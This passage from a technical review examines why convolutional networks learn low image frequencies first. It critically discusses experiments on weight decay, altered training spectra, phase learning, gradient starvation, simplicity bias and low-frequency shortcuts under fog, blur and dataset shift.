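The exponent $2/L$ holds only for filters as wide as the image. Jagadeesan, Razenshteyn and Gunasekar (2021), in *Inductive Bias of Multi-Channel Linear Convolutional Networks with Bounded Weight Norm*, calculated the smallest sum of squared weights with which a two-layer linear CNN can produce a given classifier, for different filter widths. For a row of $D$ pixels and a filter one pixel wide, it is proportional to the ordinary length of the weight vector $v$, so no frequency pattern is cheaper than another. For a filter two pixels wide, it is

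$$2\sqrt{D}\,\sqrt{\inf_{-1<\alpha<1}\;\sum_f \frac{|\hat v(f)|^2}{1+\alpha\cos(2\pi f/D)}}.$$

The number $\alpha$ takes the value that minimises the total. At $\alpha=0.9$, a coefficient at the highest frequency counts 19 times as much as one at frequency zero, and at $\alpha=-0.9$ the weighting reverses. A classifier that stays near one end of the spectrum therefore has a small total, and one that mixes both ends has a large one. Neighbouring frequencies always have similar weights, so a narrow filter favours broad bands over the isolated frequencies that full-width filters favour. Adding filters to the layer does not change the total for grey images.

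Trained filters tend to be smooth. *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification* (2025) split every 3×3 filter of a VGG16 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet into nine cosine patterns. Most of the energy was in the constant pattern and the gradients from one side to the other, whereas in randomly initialized filters it was spread evenly. But a filter's smoothness across three pixels is a weak guide to which image frequencies it responds to, since a gradient filter ignores uniform areas and responds to edges.

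### Weight decay and dropout in a ResNet-18

Lu (2025), in *Frequency Regularization*, tracked the filters of a ResNet-18 during 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. One network had no regularisation, one had strong weight decay (0.001) and one used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step. Lu measured the high-frequency energy of the first layer's 3×3 filters at the start and the end of training, and defined the spectral suppression ratio as

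$$\text{SSR} = \frac{E_{\text{start}}-E_{\text{end}}}{E_{\text{start}}}.$$

A negative value means that the energy grew.

| Training | SSR | High-frequency energy at the end, relative to the start | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | −4.463 | 5.5 times | 92.03% |
| Weight decay | −1.397 | 2.4 times | 94.46% |
| Dropout | −1.598 | 2.6 times | 91.65% |

High-frequency energy grew 3.2 times less with weight decay than without it, and 2.8 times less with dropout. Lu concludes that weight decay acts as a low-pass filter, but this does not follow from the ratio, which leaves out low-frequency energy. Weight decay shrinks weights in general, and an equal reduction at all frequencies would give the same ratio. ResNet-18 also rescales the output of its convolutional layers, so shrinking a whole filter evenly would not change the predictions. The division into high and low frequencies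 is coarse, because a 3×3 filter has only three distinct distances from zero frequency, which correspond to 0, about 11 and about 15 cycles on a 32×32 image.

Lu also fitted a small fully connected network to a sum of three sine waves. Moderate weight decay reduced the explained share of variance by 3% for the slowest wave, 43% for the middle one and 34% for the fastest. The effect was selective but did not increase steadily with frequency, and it concerns the frequency of the fitted function rather than spatial frequency in images.

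Godfrey and colleagues caution that sensitivity measured by gradients covers only a small part of robustness and leaves out corrupted images and shifted test sets. Lu tested two corruptions on ResNet-18s trained with and without weight decay. The network with weight decay was more than 6% more accurate on low-resolution images, which lack fine detail, but it lost accuracy faster as Lu added Gaussian pixel noise. Lu suggests that it had become too specialised in clean, smooth images. The noise result does not fit the low-pass account well, because most of the energy of pixel noise lies at high frequencies, and a network that filtered out those frequencies would largely ignore the noise.

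## Experiments that change the frequency content of the training data

Researchers have edited training images and watched the first stages of training to test three possible explanations for why CNNs learn low image frequencies first. If the network and gradient descent alone set the order, it should stay the same whatever images the network trains on. If the power spectrum of photographs sets the order, giving fine detail more power should make the network learn it sooner. If the network starts with whatever best separates the classes, the order should depend on the labels.

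### Raising the power of fine detail in CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues trained a set of convolution filters to give CIFAR-10 images a new power spectrum with a peak at high frequencies. For each image $X$ the filters produced an altered image $X'$, and training minimised

$$\sum_k \left(P_k(X')-P_k^{\text{target}}\right)^2 + \lVert X'-X\rVert^2,$$

where $P_k$ is the power at frequency $k$, summed over all directions. The first term pulls the spectrum towards the target, and the second keeps the picture recognisable. They then put the original low frequencies back, so that only the high ones differed from the original.

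They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 with the same target spectrum. In one, they applied the same filters to every image. In the other, they trained separate filters for each of the ten classes, so the added detail differed by class. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of class information at a fixed spectrum, and comparing either with the original CIFAR-10 shows the effect of extra power.

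In the first few epochs, the spectrum of the input gradient developed in much the same way on both altered datasets. Averaged over the first three epochs, it had roughly the shape of the training images' own power spectrum. The regression formula gives a reason to expect this. Starting from zero, the weight on wave $k$ is at first $c_k t$, and for labels with a variance of 1, the covariance $c_k$ equals $\rho_k\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is the wave's correlation with the label and $\lambda_k$ its variance. Early in training, the squared sensitivity is therefore

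$$w_k^2 \approx \rho_k^2\,\lambda_k\,t^2 .$$

If all frequencies correlate about equally well with the label, this is the power spectrum multiplied by a constant.

Accuracy did not follow the spectrum in the same way. Lin and colleagues tested each network on the high-frequency part of its own altered test set and averaged three runs:

| Training and test images | Above 10 cycles | Above 12 | Above 14 | Above 16 | Above 18 |
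|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 27.2% | 14.3% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| More high-frequency power, same filters for all classes | 20.4% | 15.5% | 12.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| More high-frequency power, different filters per class | 79.0% | 68.2% | 42.4% | 30.4% | 30.9% |

Extra power made the high band useful to the network only when the added detail differed between classes. The researchers altered each test image with the filters of its own class, which added information about the correct class to the high band. The 68.2% result therefore does not mean that the network had learned to use the fine detail of real photographs.

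The fall from 27.2% to 15.5% is less certain than the rise. Lin and colleagues trained these networks for 150 epochs, and their main network, which trained for longer, scored 15.9% on ordinary images above 12 cycles, almost the same as the network trained with shared filters. It is also unclear why shared filters should reduce accuracy. A plain convolution can only strengthen or weaken waves that the picture already contains, so it would leave most of the class information in place.

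### Low frequencies from the wrong class

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues left the power spectrum almost unchanged but broke the link between low frequencies and labels. They combined the high frequencies of each CIFAR-10 image with the low frequencies of a random image from another class, and kept the label of the high-frequency image. A network that learned only features that predict the label would not use the low frequencies, even at the start of training.

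The network's gradient still peaked at low frequencies in the early epochs, but the peak moved to high frequencies much sooner than in ordinary training. By the end, the network had learned to use the informative band. On ordinary test images filtered to keep only frequencies above 12 cycles, it scored 64.2%, compared with 15.9% for a normally trained network. On images filtered to keep only frequencies up to 12 cycles, it scored 9.5%, which is chance level, while the normally trained network scored 81.5%.

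This is the most direct evidence that high power in a frequency band can make a network sensitive to that band even when the band does not help it predict the label. But the evidence comes from gradients, which measure sensitivity, and accuracy early in training cannot have depended on the low band because that band held almost no usable information about the label.

The low frequencies did carry a little information about the label. They always came from a different class, so recognising that class would rule out one of the ten answers. Each label's average low-frequency content therefore deviated from the overall average by one ninth of the usual amount, in the opposite direction, which divides $\rho_k^2$ by 81 in the regression formula. Under a 1/f² spectrum, the one-cycle wave has 144 times the power of the 12-cycle wave, so even this weak clue could produce an early low-frequency peak.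 Power would still explain why the network learned such a weak clue first.

### Synthetic classes confined to one band

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (*What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, 2023) built artificial images and controlled which frequencies each class contained. They divided the spectrum of a 32×32 image into four bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest). For each image, they picked at least eight waves at random from the bands allowed for its class. The probability of picking a wave at distance $r$ from frequency zero was proportional to $1/(r+1)$, which made low frequencies more prominent, as they are in photographs.

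They made four datasets of four classes each. In the dataset biased towards B4, for example, the classes were as follows:

| Class | Bands | Fixed pattern of eight diagonal waves |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | B1, B2, B3 | Yes |
| C1 | B1, B2, B3 | No |
| C2 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | No |
| C3 | B4 only | No |

The other three datasets used B1, B2 or B3 instead of B4. If networks always learned low-frequency classes first, they should have learned C3 early on the B1 dataset and late on the B4 dataset.

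Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tracked the F1 score of each class over the first 500 training steps. The F1 score is high only if the network finds most images of a class and rarely applies that label to others. C3 led in all four datasets, followed by C0, which has a fixed pattern. AlexNet, ResNet-9 and VGG16 also learned C3 quickly. At 128 images per step, the 500 steps cover 64,000 images, whereas Lin and colleagues' network had trained on about a million before its gradient peak settled at high frequencies.

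The result rules out a fixed rule that networks learn low-frequency classes first. It is less clear whether the networks learned high frequencies first. Because C2 also contains B4, C3 differs from it in lacking the three lower bands, not in having fine detail. A network that responded only to low frequencies could therefore learn C3 quickly by detecting their absence. One could test this by showing the network a C3 image with B4 removed, which is blank. If the network still classifies it as C3, it has learned the absence of low frequencies.

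### Zebras and hummingbirds

Photographs do not come with such clean differences between classes, so Wang and colleagues devised a measure that compares average spectra. For each class $c$ and frequency $(u,v)$, let $E_c(u,v)$ be the average amplitude over all images of the class. The accumulative difference of class-wise average spectrum, or ADCS, is

$$\text{ADCS}_c(u,v)=\sum_{c'\neq c}\operatorname{sign}\big(E_c(u,v)-E_{c'}(u,v)\big).$$

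A class's score at a given frequency is the number of classes with a lower average amplitude there minus the number with a higher one. With ten classes, the score runs from −9 for the class with the lowest amplitude to 9 for the class with the highest. The score does not reflect the size of the differences, so a class whose amplitude is 1% higher than every other class's gets the same score as one whose amplitude is ten times higher. It also leaves out phase and the variation between images of the same class.

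Wang and colleagues compared the frequency content of the classes in ImageNet-10, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Zebras had unusually high amplitudes in the middle and high frequencies, as their stripes would suggest. Hummingbirds had much lower amplitudes than other classes across almost the whole spectrum. The researchers then trained a ResNet-18 and tested it repeatedly during the first 1,200 steps on low-pass and high-pass versions of the images. Precision was generally highest for zebras, meaning that the network's "zebra" answers were right more often than its answers for other classes. Recall was generally highest for hummingbirds, meaning that it missed a smaller share of them than of other classes.

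The two classes with the most distinctive spectra were therefore among the first that the network recognised. The test itself may partly explain the hummingbird result. Filtering removes energy from every picture, so if hummingbird pictures stand out by having little energy, a filtered picture of any class will look more like a hummingbird. A network that answers "hummingbird" too often gets high recall for that class. However, Wang and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 and a VGG16 generally had higher precision as well as higher recall for both classes, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

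In their supplement, Wang and colleagues caution against using the measure to predict directly which class a network will learn first. The supplement also describes hummingbirds as having high energy at many high frequencies, which does not fit the account in the main text. They then looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class, but they did this on networks that had already been trained.

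### Why phase is hard to learn

Lin and colleagues changed the power in each frequency band, and Wang and colleagues changed which bands each class contained. Ricci and colleagues separated power from class information more completely by making classes that differ only in phase. They had seen a small network rely on amplitudes before phases with cotton and lace, so they asked how many examples a network needs when amplitudes don't distinguish the classes.

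Their model starts with random noise whose statistics are the same at every position in a row of $N$ pixels. Its Fourier coefficients are $\rho_k e^{i\varphi_k}$, with phases $\varphi_k$ spread evenly over all angles. For the second class, they altered the phase of a single wave:

$$\psi = \varphi + \varepsilon\sin\varphi + U .$$

The sine term makes some phases more common than others. Alone, this would change the correlations between pairs of pixels, which a classifier could easily detect. The random number $U$ prevents this by shifting the wave's phase by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The two classes then have the same average and the same pairwise correlations, and differ only in statistics that involve four pixel values at once.

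Ricci and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron to tell the classes apart, using each example once. They fixed the length of its weight vector at 1, so the neuron learns by turning the vector towards the altered wave. The overlap $\alpha$ between the vector and the wave is about $1/\sqrt N$ at random initialization. If every direction in the data has the same variance, the leading term in the part of the loss that rewards alignment is proportional to $\alpha^4$, because the classes first differ at fourth order. The gradient towards the wave is then proportional to $\alpha^3$, which is very small at the start.

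A rough calculation shows where the cube comes from. With step size $\delta$, each example adds about $\delta\alpha^3$ to the overlap. It also adds random noise to all $N$ weights, and restoring the vector to length 1 then shrinks the overlap by about $\delta^2 N\alpha$. The pull wins only if $\delta$ is smaller than about $\alpha^2/N = 1/N^2$. The time needed to increase the overlap substantially is

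$$\frac{\alpha}{\delta\alpha^3}=\frac{1}{\delta\alpha^2}\approx N^3 .$$

Ricci and colleagues proved rigorously that the neuron fails if the number of examples is much smaller than $N^3$ and succeeds if it is much larger than $N^3\log^2 N$. For a grey image of 32×32 pixels, $N^3$ is about 1.1 billion, whereas CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. If the classes differed in their pairwise correlations, the reward would begin with $\alpha^2$, and the same calculation would give roughly $N$ examples, or about a thousand.

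### How a steep spectrum helps

Networks learn to use phase from ordinary collections of photographs, so something must make it easier. Ricci and colleagues showed that if the altered wave has variance $\lambda$, the reward for alignment is multiplied by $\lambda^2$. Suppose the wave is among the strongest, with a variance of about $\sqrt N$. The reward at the start is then about $N\alpha^4$, which is about $\alpha^2$ because $\alpha^2$ is about $1/N$. Learning can therefore begin about as fast as if the classes differed in their pairwise correlations, even though both classes have the same spectrum.

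This step remains a conjecture because Ricci and colleagues did not calculate one of the random terms in the training dynamics. In the simulation that supports it, they used 300 inputs and gave a large variance to six waves, one of which carried the phase change. The neuron had partly aligned with the group of strong waves after about 100,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about a million, compared with an $N^3$ of 27 million.

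Another experiment tested the idea on images, using three versions of each dataset. The first kept the original images. The second set every Fourier amplitude to 1, which made the spectrum flat. The third gave all classes the same amplitudes, but with the steep spectrum of real images. On patches of cotton and lace, the small network began to learn much later with the flat spectrum than with the steep one, although in both versions only the phase carried class information.

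The same ordering appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes, and in another trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100 it held for both ordinary gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight. For ImageNet, the researchers also subtracted each class's average image and gave all three versions the same overall mean and contrast, so differences in colour or brightness between classes cannot explain the result.

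The CNN tests show that the spectrum affects the speed of learning even when it cannot help with classification. They do not show which frequencies the network learned first, because Ricci and colleagues studied amplitude and phase regardless of frequency. Flattening the spectrum may also have slowed the networks simply because it raises the highest frequencies, which often contain camera noise, to the same strength as the lowest.

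### What the network contributes

In all these experiments, the frequency content of the images changed the network's behaviour early in training, and it affects fully trained networks too. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies of every training image, then measured the smallest change within each frequency band that would make the network give a different answer. Networks trained on ordinary MNIST and ImageNet images were easiest to fool with low-frequency changes. Networks trained on the swapped images were easiest to fool with high-frequency changes, but their sensitivity profile was not an exact mirror image of the original.

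Swapping an image's low and high frequencies keeps all its information, and a fully connected network with isotropic random initial weights would learn equally well from both versions. So if a CNN's results on the swapped images don't mirror its results on the originals, the difference is a sign of bias in the CNN.

*Neural Anisotropy Directions* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), a companion work by the same researchers, measured those preferences using two-class datasets of 32×32 grey images in which a single wave revealed the label. Every other direction contained random noise of equal strength. The researchers made one such dataset for each Fourier wave, with 10,000 training images. The datasets differed only in the choice of wave, so any difference in difficulty had to come from the network.

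Even DenseNet-121, a very large CNN, generalised well for only a few of the waves, while logistic regression, a weighted sum of pixels, did better. Except for the small LeNet, the networks fitted the training images almost perfectly in every case. With less noise, some waves still took far more training steps than others.

Removing the pooling layers made accuracy much more even across frequencies, so pooling was a major source of the difference. A pooling layer averages neighbouring values and keeps fewer of them, which can make distinct waves identical. In a row of 32 pixels reduced to 16, a wave with 13 cycles turns into one with 3 cycles. Averaging pairs of neighbours preserves 96% of the amplitude of the 3-cycle wave but only 29% of that of the 13-cycle wave. Noise in the 3-cycle wave therefore largely drowns out a label carried by the 13-cycle wave, while a label carried by the 3-cycle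 wave comes through well.

Pooling favours low frequencies in this example, but whole networks did not show such a simple preference. The researchers estimated which patterns each untrained architecture would find easiest to use, and these did not run steadily from low to high frequency. For a ResNet-18, they were spread across the spectrum like the teeth of a comb. When the researchers swapped the content of CIFAR-10 photographs along the easiest patterns with the content along the hardest, the networks still fitted the training images, but their test accuracy fell considerably.

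In experiments with signals, architectures differed in the order they learned frequencies, even when every frequency was equally strong. In *Spectral Considerations on Unsupervised Time-domain EEG Representation Learning with Deep Networks*, Aquilué-Llorens, Puigseslloses and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct a signal, on mixtures of ten waves from 5 to 50 cycles per second. When all the waves had the same amplitude, a recurrent network, which processes the signal one moment at a time, recovered the slow ones first. A convolutional network and a transformer-based one recovered all ten at nearly the same time.

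Aquilué-Llorens and colleagues then made the amplitudes fall as $1/f^{0.75}$ to approximate brain recordings. All three networks now recovered the slow waves first. At that slope, the fastest wave has about a thirty-second of the power of the slowest and contributes proportionally less to the squared error. The convolutional network therefore learned low frequencies first only when they had more power in the data. However, these networks were reconstructing one-dimensional signals, and a classifier's loss does not directly reward reproducing the strongest waves.

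Convolution can also weaken the learning order that the data would otherwise impose. Wang and Pehlevan found that fully connected networks trained to generate faces produced the broad outline of a face early on, whereas convolutional networks first produced small coherent patches with no overall face. They suggest this happens because each small filter changes many frequencies at once.

### Where power and class separation disagree

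In photographs, low frequencies are strong and the average images of different classes also differ mainly at low frequencies, so both explanations predict that low frequencies come first. The regression formula shows how the two factors combine. At the start of training, wave $k$ removes error at the rate

$$c_k^2=\rho_k^2\,\lambda_k .$$

Under a 1/f² spectrum, a wave with 12 cycles has a thirty-sixth of the power of a wave with 2 cycles. The 12-cycle wave reduces the error faster at first only if its correlation with the label is more than six times as large. The two accounts differ when a high-power band predicts the class poorly or a low-power band predicts it very well, for example when fine surface texture identifies a material and broad shading varies at random.

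The regression formula suggests a way to vary a frequency band's power and its correlation with the label separately in a modern CNN, such as a ConvNeXt trained on full-sized images. One could give photographs random labels and replace two of their frequency bands, one low and one high, with noise plus a faint class-specific pattern, much as Ortega Caro and colleagues hid patterns in CIFAR-10. Multiplying a whole band by a constant would raise its power without changing its correlation with the label. To raise the correlation with almost no change in power, one could make the pattern match the label more often. The two bands would need equal power per coefficient, because the high band contains many more coefficients.

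About every hundred steps, the network would then classify test images in which each of the two bands contains the pattern of a different class. Unlike gradients, its predictions would show which band it was using.

| Training images | If power sets the order | If class separation sets it | If the network sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal power, equally reliable patterns | No preference | No preference | One band first |
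| High band has more power | High band first | No preference | Same band as in the first row |
| High band has the more reliable pattern | No preference | High band first | Same band as in the first row |
| Low band has more power, high band is more reliable | Low band first | High band first | Same band as in the first row |

If the regression formula held for CNNs, the outcome in the last row would depend on each band's power and its correlation with the label. A low band with ten times the power per coefficient would be learned first unless the high band's correlation with the label was more than about three times as large. In Ricci and colleagues' simulation, a neuron turned towards strong waves unrelated to the classes, which suggests that power may matter even more in a nonlinear network. Preconditioning the gradients could also change the outcome.

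## The case that early low-frequency features fail under distribution shift

The order in which a network learns frequencies can matter because the network may not go on to learn everything useful. An early feature that classifies most training images correctly removes most of the error that drives further learning. If that feature is broad shading or background colour, fog or a new camera can change it, and the finer features that could have replaced it may be too weak to help.

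### Gradient starvation

Classifiers with two classes usually train on the logistic loss. Let the margin $m$ be the network's score multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The loss and its downward slope are

$$\ell(m)=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad -\frac{d\ell}{dm}=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

The slope of the loss multiplies each image's contribution to the gradient. It is 0.5 at the start of training, when scores are near zero, but falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and about 0.018 at a margin of 4. An image that the network already classifies confidently therefore has almost no further effect on the weights.

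Suppose two waves, with 2 and 12 cycles, both predict the label correctly in every training image, and amplitude falls as 1/f. The slow wave has six times the amplitude, so a weighted sum trained from zero gives it six times the weight, and it contributes 36 times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 4, the slow wave accounts for 3.89 of it and the fast wave for 0.11. If fog then removes the slow wave, slight noise is enough to reverse the answer, even though the fast wave is a perfect predictor. Longer training doesn't change the proportion, and the margin grows more and more slowly, taking about 50 times as many steps to go from 4 to 8 as from 0 to 4.

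*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case in which all examples contain one feature and only some contain a second. The common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition for very wide networks. They took the gradient of the output for each training example, multiplied it by the example's label, and used singular value decomposition to split the resulting matrix into features. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, its singular value, and the fully trained network has a response $z_j^*$ to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

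$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that making $i$ stronger makes the trained network respond less to $j$. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker when the network trains with weight decay and the features overlap slightly across the examples. The proof needs this small overlap, and photographs do not fit the condition well.

In this theory, a feature's strength does not depend on the labels, because multiplying rows of a matrix by $+1$ or $-1$ leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged. Şirin and colleagues, who use the theorem to explain their results on texture, mistakenly describe strong features as those that align closely with the labels. The correct reading fits their argument better. When the model is a weighted sum of pixels, the rows of the matrix are the images, and the squared strengths are proportional to the variances of the principal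 directions. In photographs, the strong features are then the low-frequency waves.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits labelled as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images. They then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the squared size of the network's outputs, which discourages large margins. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained only on grey digits.

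The penalised network had still learned colour. On blank coloured images it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, but it was much less confident, so the shape of a digit could outweigh its colour. On celebrity portraits, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's accuracy at recognising blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training set, from 40% to 83%, but lowered its average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the penalty for the digits on the test images, so the digit result shows what is possible rather than what a user could expect. They also point out that starvation can help when training and test images share the same dominant features, because it keeps the network from fitting weak features that may be noise.

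Images that the early feature misclassifies still produce large gradients. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that, in one strongly imbalanced setting, examples that contradicted a shortcut produced 9 to 17 times as much gradient as examples that agreed with it. But one-layer models that relied on the shortcut kept relying on it. The gradients from the two groups pointed in nearly opposite directions throughout training.

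A network can also learn a useful feature and then discard it in later layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that the earlier layers of the networks it studied encoded misleading features, while later layers progressively discarded the useful ones, with the last layer playing a major part.

### Simple features before complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result from a different starting point in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. The boundary needs one piece if positive examples have high values and negative examples have low values, and two if the values of one class lie between two groups of the other.

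They proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on both kinds of feature, relies almost entirely on the one-cut feature, even if the other separates the classes by a wider gap. For the one-cut feature, the label multiplied by the feature's value always has the same sign, so every example pushes the weight in the same direction. For the other feature, the pushes largely cancel. Morwani, Batra and colleagues later developed a more general definition and theory of simplicity bias for such networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023).

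Shah and colleagues made images by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four deep CNNs, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the test images had no effect on the networks' outputs, although a network trained on the photographs alone scored 95.4%.

Simplicity bias can also lower accuracy when the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. In another experiment, the simplest feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the more complex features could give 100%. Fully connected networks scored 94% to 95%. Removing the simple feature from the data raised their accuracy to 100%. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training solved the problem.

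Both theories describe what happens after a network learns a feature early, and neither requires that feature to be low-frequency. By Shah and colleagues' measure, a one-pixel checkerboard score is as simple as average brightness, because both are weighted sums of pixels. In photographs, broad shading has an advantage because it has more power than fine detail. Experiments on images are needed to test whether it keeps networks from learning finer detail and whether this reduces accuracy.

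### Removing the lowest frequencies

Şirin and colleagues ran the most extensive of these experiments. They deleted single diagonals of the cosine transform from the test images. They also removed a growing number of the lowest diagonals from both the training and test images, and trained a new network for each number.

By their definition, a network has a low-frequency shortcut if its accuracy depends heavily on a few of the lowest diagonals and its ID accuracy rises when those diagonals are missing from both training and test images. This definition applies to a whole network, whereas *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) looks for frequency shortcuts for single classes. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

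| Images | Number | Classes | ID accuracy without the lowest diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue under a microscope | 77,000 | 14 | Rises from 84% to 88% |
| Ground surfaces | 30,000 | 40 | Rises from 69% to 77% |
| Fabrics | 350,000 | 27 | Rises |
| Real and AI-generated pictures | 35,000 | 2 | Rises |
| Galaxies | 10,000 | 4 | Falls by about 1 point |
| Satellite photographs | 27,000 | 10 | Falls by about 1 point |
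| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | Rises by 0.6 points |

The largest gain was 10%. Şirin and colleagues almost certainly mean percentage points, though they don't say so, because they describe the gap between accuracies of 0.88 and 0.90 as 2%. The gain on CIFAR-10 is small given that repeated runs varied by about 0.3 points.

On ground surfaces, the gain appeared with all twelve combinations of optimiser settings tested. The best of the twelve scored only 71% on complete images, so poor tuning does not explain the result. Across the six settings that used ordinary gradient descent, accuracy averaged 69.0% on complete images, 76.0% without the first diagonal, and 76.8%, the highest average, without the first four. Removing the first diagonal, which is the same as subtracting each image's average colour, therefore produced about nine-tenths of the improvement.

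Deleting information cannot help an ideal classifier, so the gain shows that training on complete images left useful information unused. Şirin and colleagues suggest starvation as the reason, which is plausible, but they did not measure gradients or follow the networks during training. They therefore have only indirect evidence that the networks learned low frequencies first and that this stopped them from learning the rest.

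A network could also lose accuracy by fitting chance differences in lighting between the classes of a small training set. Sample size probably doesn't fully explain the improvement, because the ResNet-50 also improved on fabrics, with 245,000 training images. The researchers' rescaling of each filtered training set to a standard spread of pixel values may also have contributed. Removing the strongest waves and then rescaling raises the power of all the others. If the lowest diagonals held half the variance, the power of the rest would double. A linear model would learn them faster for that reason alone.

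### Fog, blur and new backgrounds

Şirin and colleagues tested out-of-distribution performance with three corruptions from ImageNet-C: fog, Gaussian blur and elastic transform, which stretches small regions of the image. The main results are for the mildest setting. Accuracy fell by up to 70 points under fog, and that largest drop almost certainly comes from the tissue images, where accuracy would have gone from 84% to about 14%, compared with 7% for guessing. Accuracy on ground surfaces started at 69%, so it could not have fallen that far, and a 70-point drop on the two-class test of AI-generated pictures would have left accuracy well below the 50% expected from guessing.

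Training and testing without the lowest-frequency diagonals recovered up to 40 points of accuracy. Accuracy under fog remained well below accuracy on clean images because fog also changes fine detail, which the filtered networks depend on more. On CIFAR-10, mild fog barely reduced accuracy, with or without filtering.

Blur had little effect on networks trained on complete images. With filtering, accuracy on blurred images rose in some cases and fell in others. Filtering forces the network to use finer detail, which often describes the texture better but which blur destroys. Networks trained on altered images face a similar trade-off between fog and noise. Results for elastic transform were in between. On galaxies and satellite photographs, filtering lowered accuracy on clean images by about 1 point but raised average accuracy over the three corruptions by up to 3 to 7 points.

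Şirin and colleagues also tested distribution shifts that do not come from an algorithm. They used the published version of NICO++, which has 89,000 photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. Removing low diagonals raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on an unfamiliar setting by up to 8 points in one test and 4 in another, and seven further combinations showed similar behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise pictures made by Midjourney and tested it on pictures made by another image generator, Glide. Filtering improved its accuracy by up to 25 points.

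### What the filter removes from the test images

Filtering changes both the network and the test image. Fog mostly alters low frequencies, which the filter removes from the image before the network receives it. Part of the recovery may therefore come from removing the fog rather than from what the network learned. The same applies to NICO++, because the filter removes part of a water scene's blue along with the rest of the average colour.

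Şirin and colleagues also tried filtering the images, adding fog, and then filtering again. On ground surfaces, accuracy came close to its level without fog. They explain that the fog does less damage in this order because its calculation uses some of the components that the first filter removed. The test therefore weakens the fog and does not separate the two effects.

The filter could help by removing fog from the test images or by letting the network learn finer features during training. To tell which, one could freeze a network trained on complete images and retrain only its last layer, on filtered images. If it then matched a network trained on filtered images when both were tested on foggy, filtered images, it must already have learned the finer features, and removing the fog would account for most of the recovery. If it scored much lower, the low frequencies had probably stopped it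 from learning those features. For now, the results on clean images are the better evidence, since they contain no fog for the filter to remove.

### How low is low

Şirin and colleagues got their best results by removing only a few diagonals of low-frequency coefficients. For fabrics, with images of 224×224 pixels, the best number was 17 of 447. These diagonals reach 8 cycles along each side of the image and hold 153 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel. For CIFAR-10, the best number was 6 of 63, which reach 2.5 cycles.

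The finer detail that helped the networks was still fairly coarse. Şirin and colleagues report that removing up to 87.5% of the diagonals from the high end did not reduce accuracy, though fabrics and CIFAR-10 showed some loss near that limit. The remaining eighth reaches about 28 cycles across the image, which an image 56 pixels wide could show. In their study of CLIP, Chang and colleagues counted the lowest quarter of the frequency range as low, and on a 224-pixel image that band extends to at least 28 cycles. By their cut-off, the useful "higher" frequencies in the texture experiments are nearly all low. The term "low-frequency shortcut" is therefore too broad for this finding, which is that the networks used average colour and the broadest shading at the expense of coarse and medium-sized patterns.

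The networks depended even more on the lowest diagonal at lower resolution. On tissue images, it contributed 24% of accuracy at 224 pixels, 33% at 112 and 35% at 56, a rise similar to the one on ground surfaces. Şirin and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail, which concentrates information in the low frequencies. Filter size may matter as much, because a filter of fixed size covers more of a small image and can detect broad shading more easily.

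Other variations point to shading across the whole picture. Applying the cosine transform to small blocks and removing the lowest diagonals in each generally worked less well than filtering the whole picture at once. Filtering only the brightness channel or only the colour channels was not enough.

### Transformers and pretrained models

The pattern also appears in vision transformers. Şirin and colleagues trained two vision transformers and two CNNs on three texture datasets, and filtering improved ID accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations. The exceptions were the two transformers on fabrics. The fabric images show people wearing the clothes, so backgrounds and body shapes add a lot of low-frequency variation. Removing a single diagonal shifted a ResNet-50 towards finer detail, but the small transformer still depended on the lowest remaining frequencies.

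They also tested large pretrained models. In each case they kept the model's weights fixed and trained one linear layer on its outputs.

| Model | Parameters | Images | Effect of removing the lowest diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (trained on images alone) | 86 million | Ground surfaces | ID accuracy up by as much as 1.5 points, OOD by 4 |
| DINOv3 (its successor) | 840 million | Ground surfaces | Stable at first, then falls |
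| CLIP (images and captions) | 151 million | Ground surfaces | Falls sharply |
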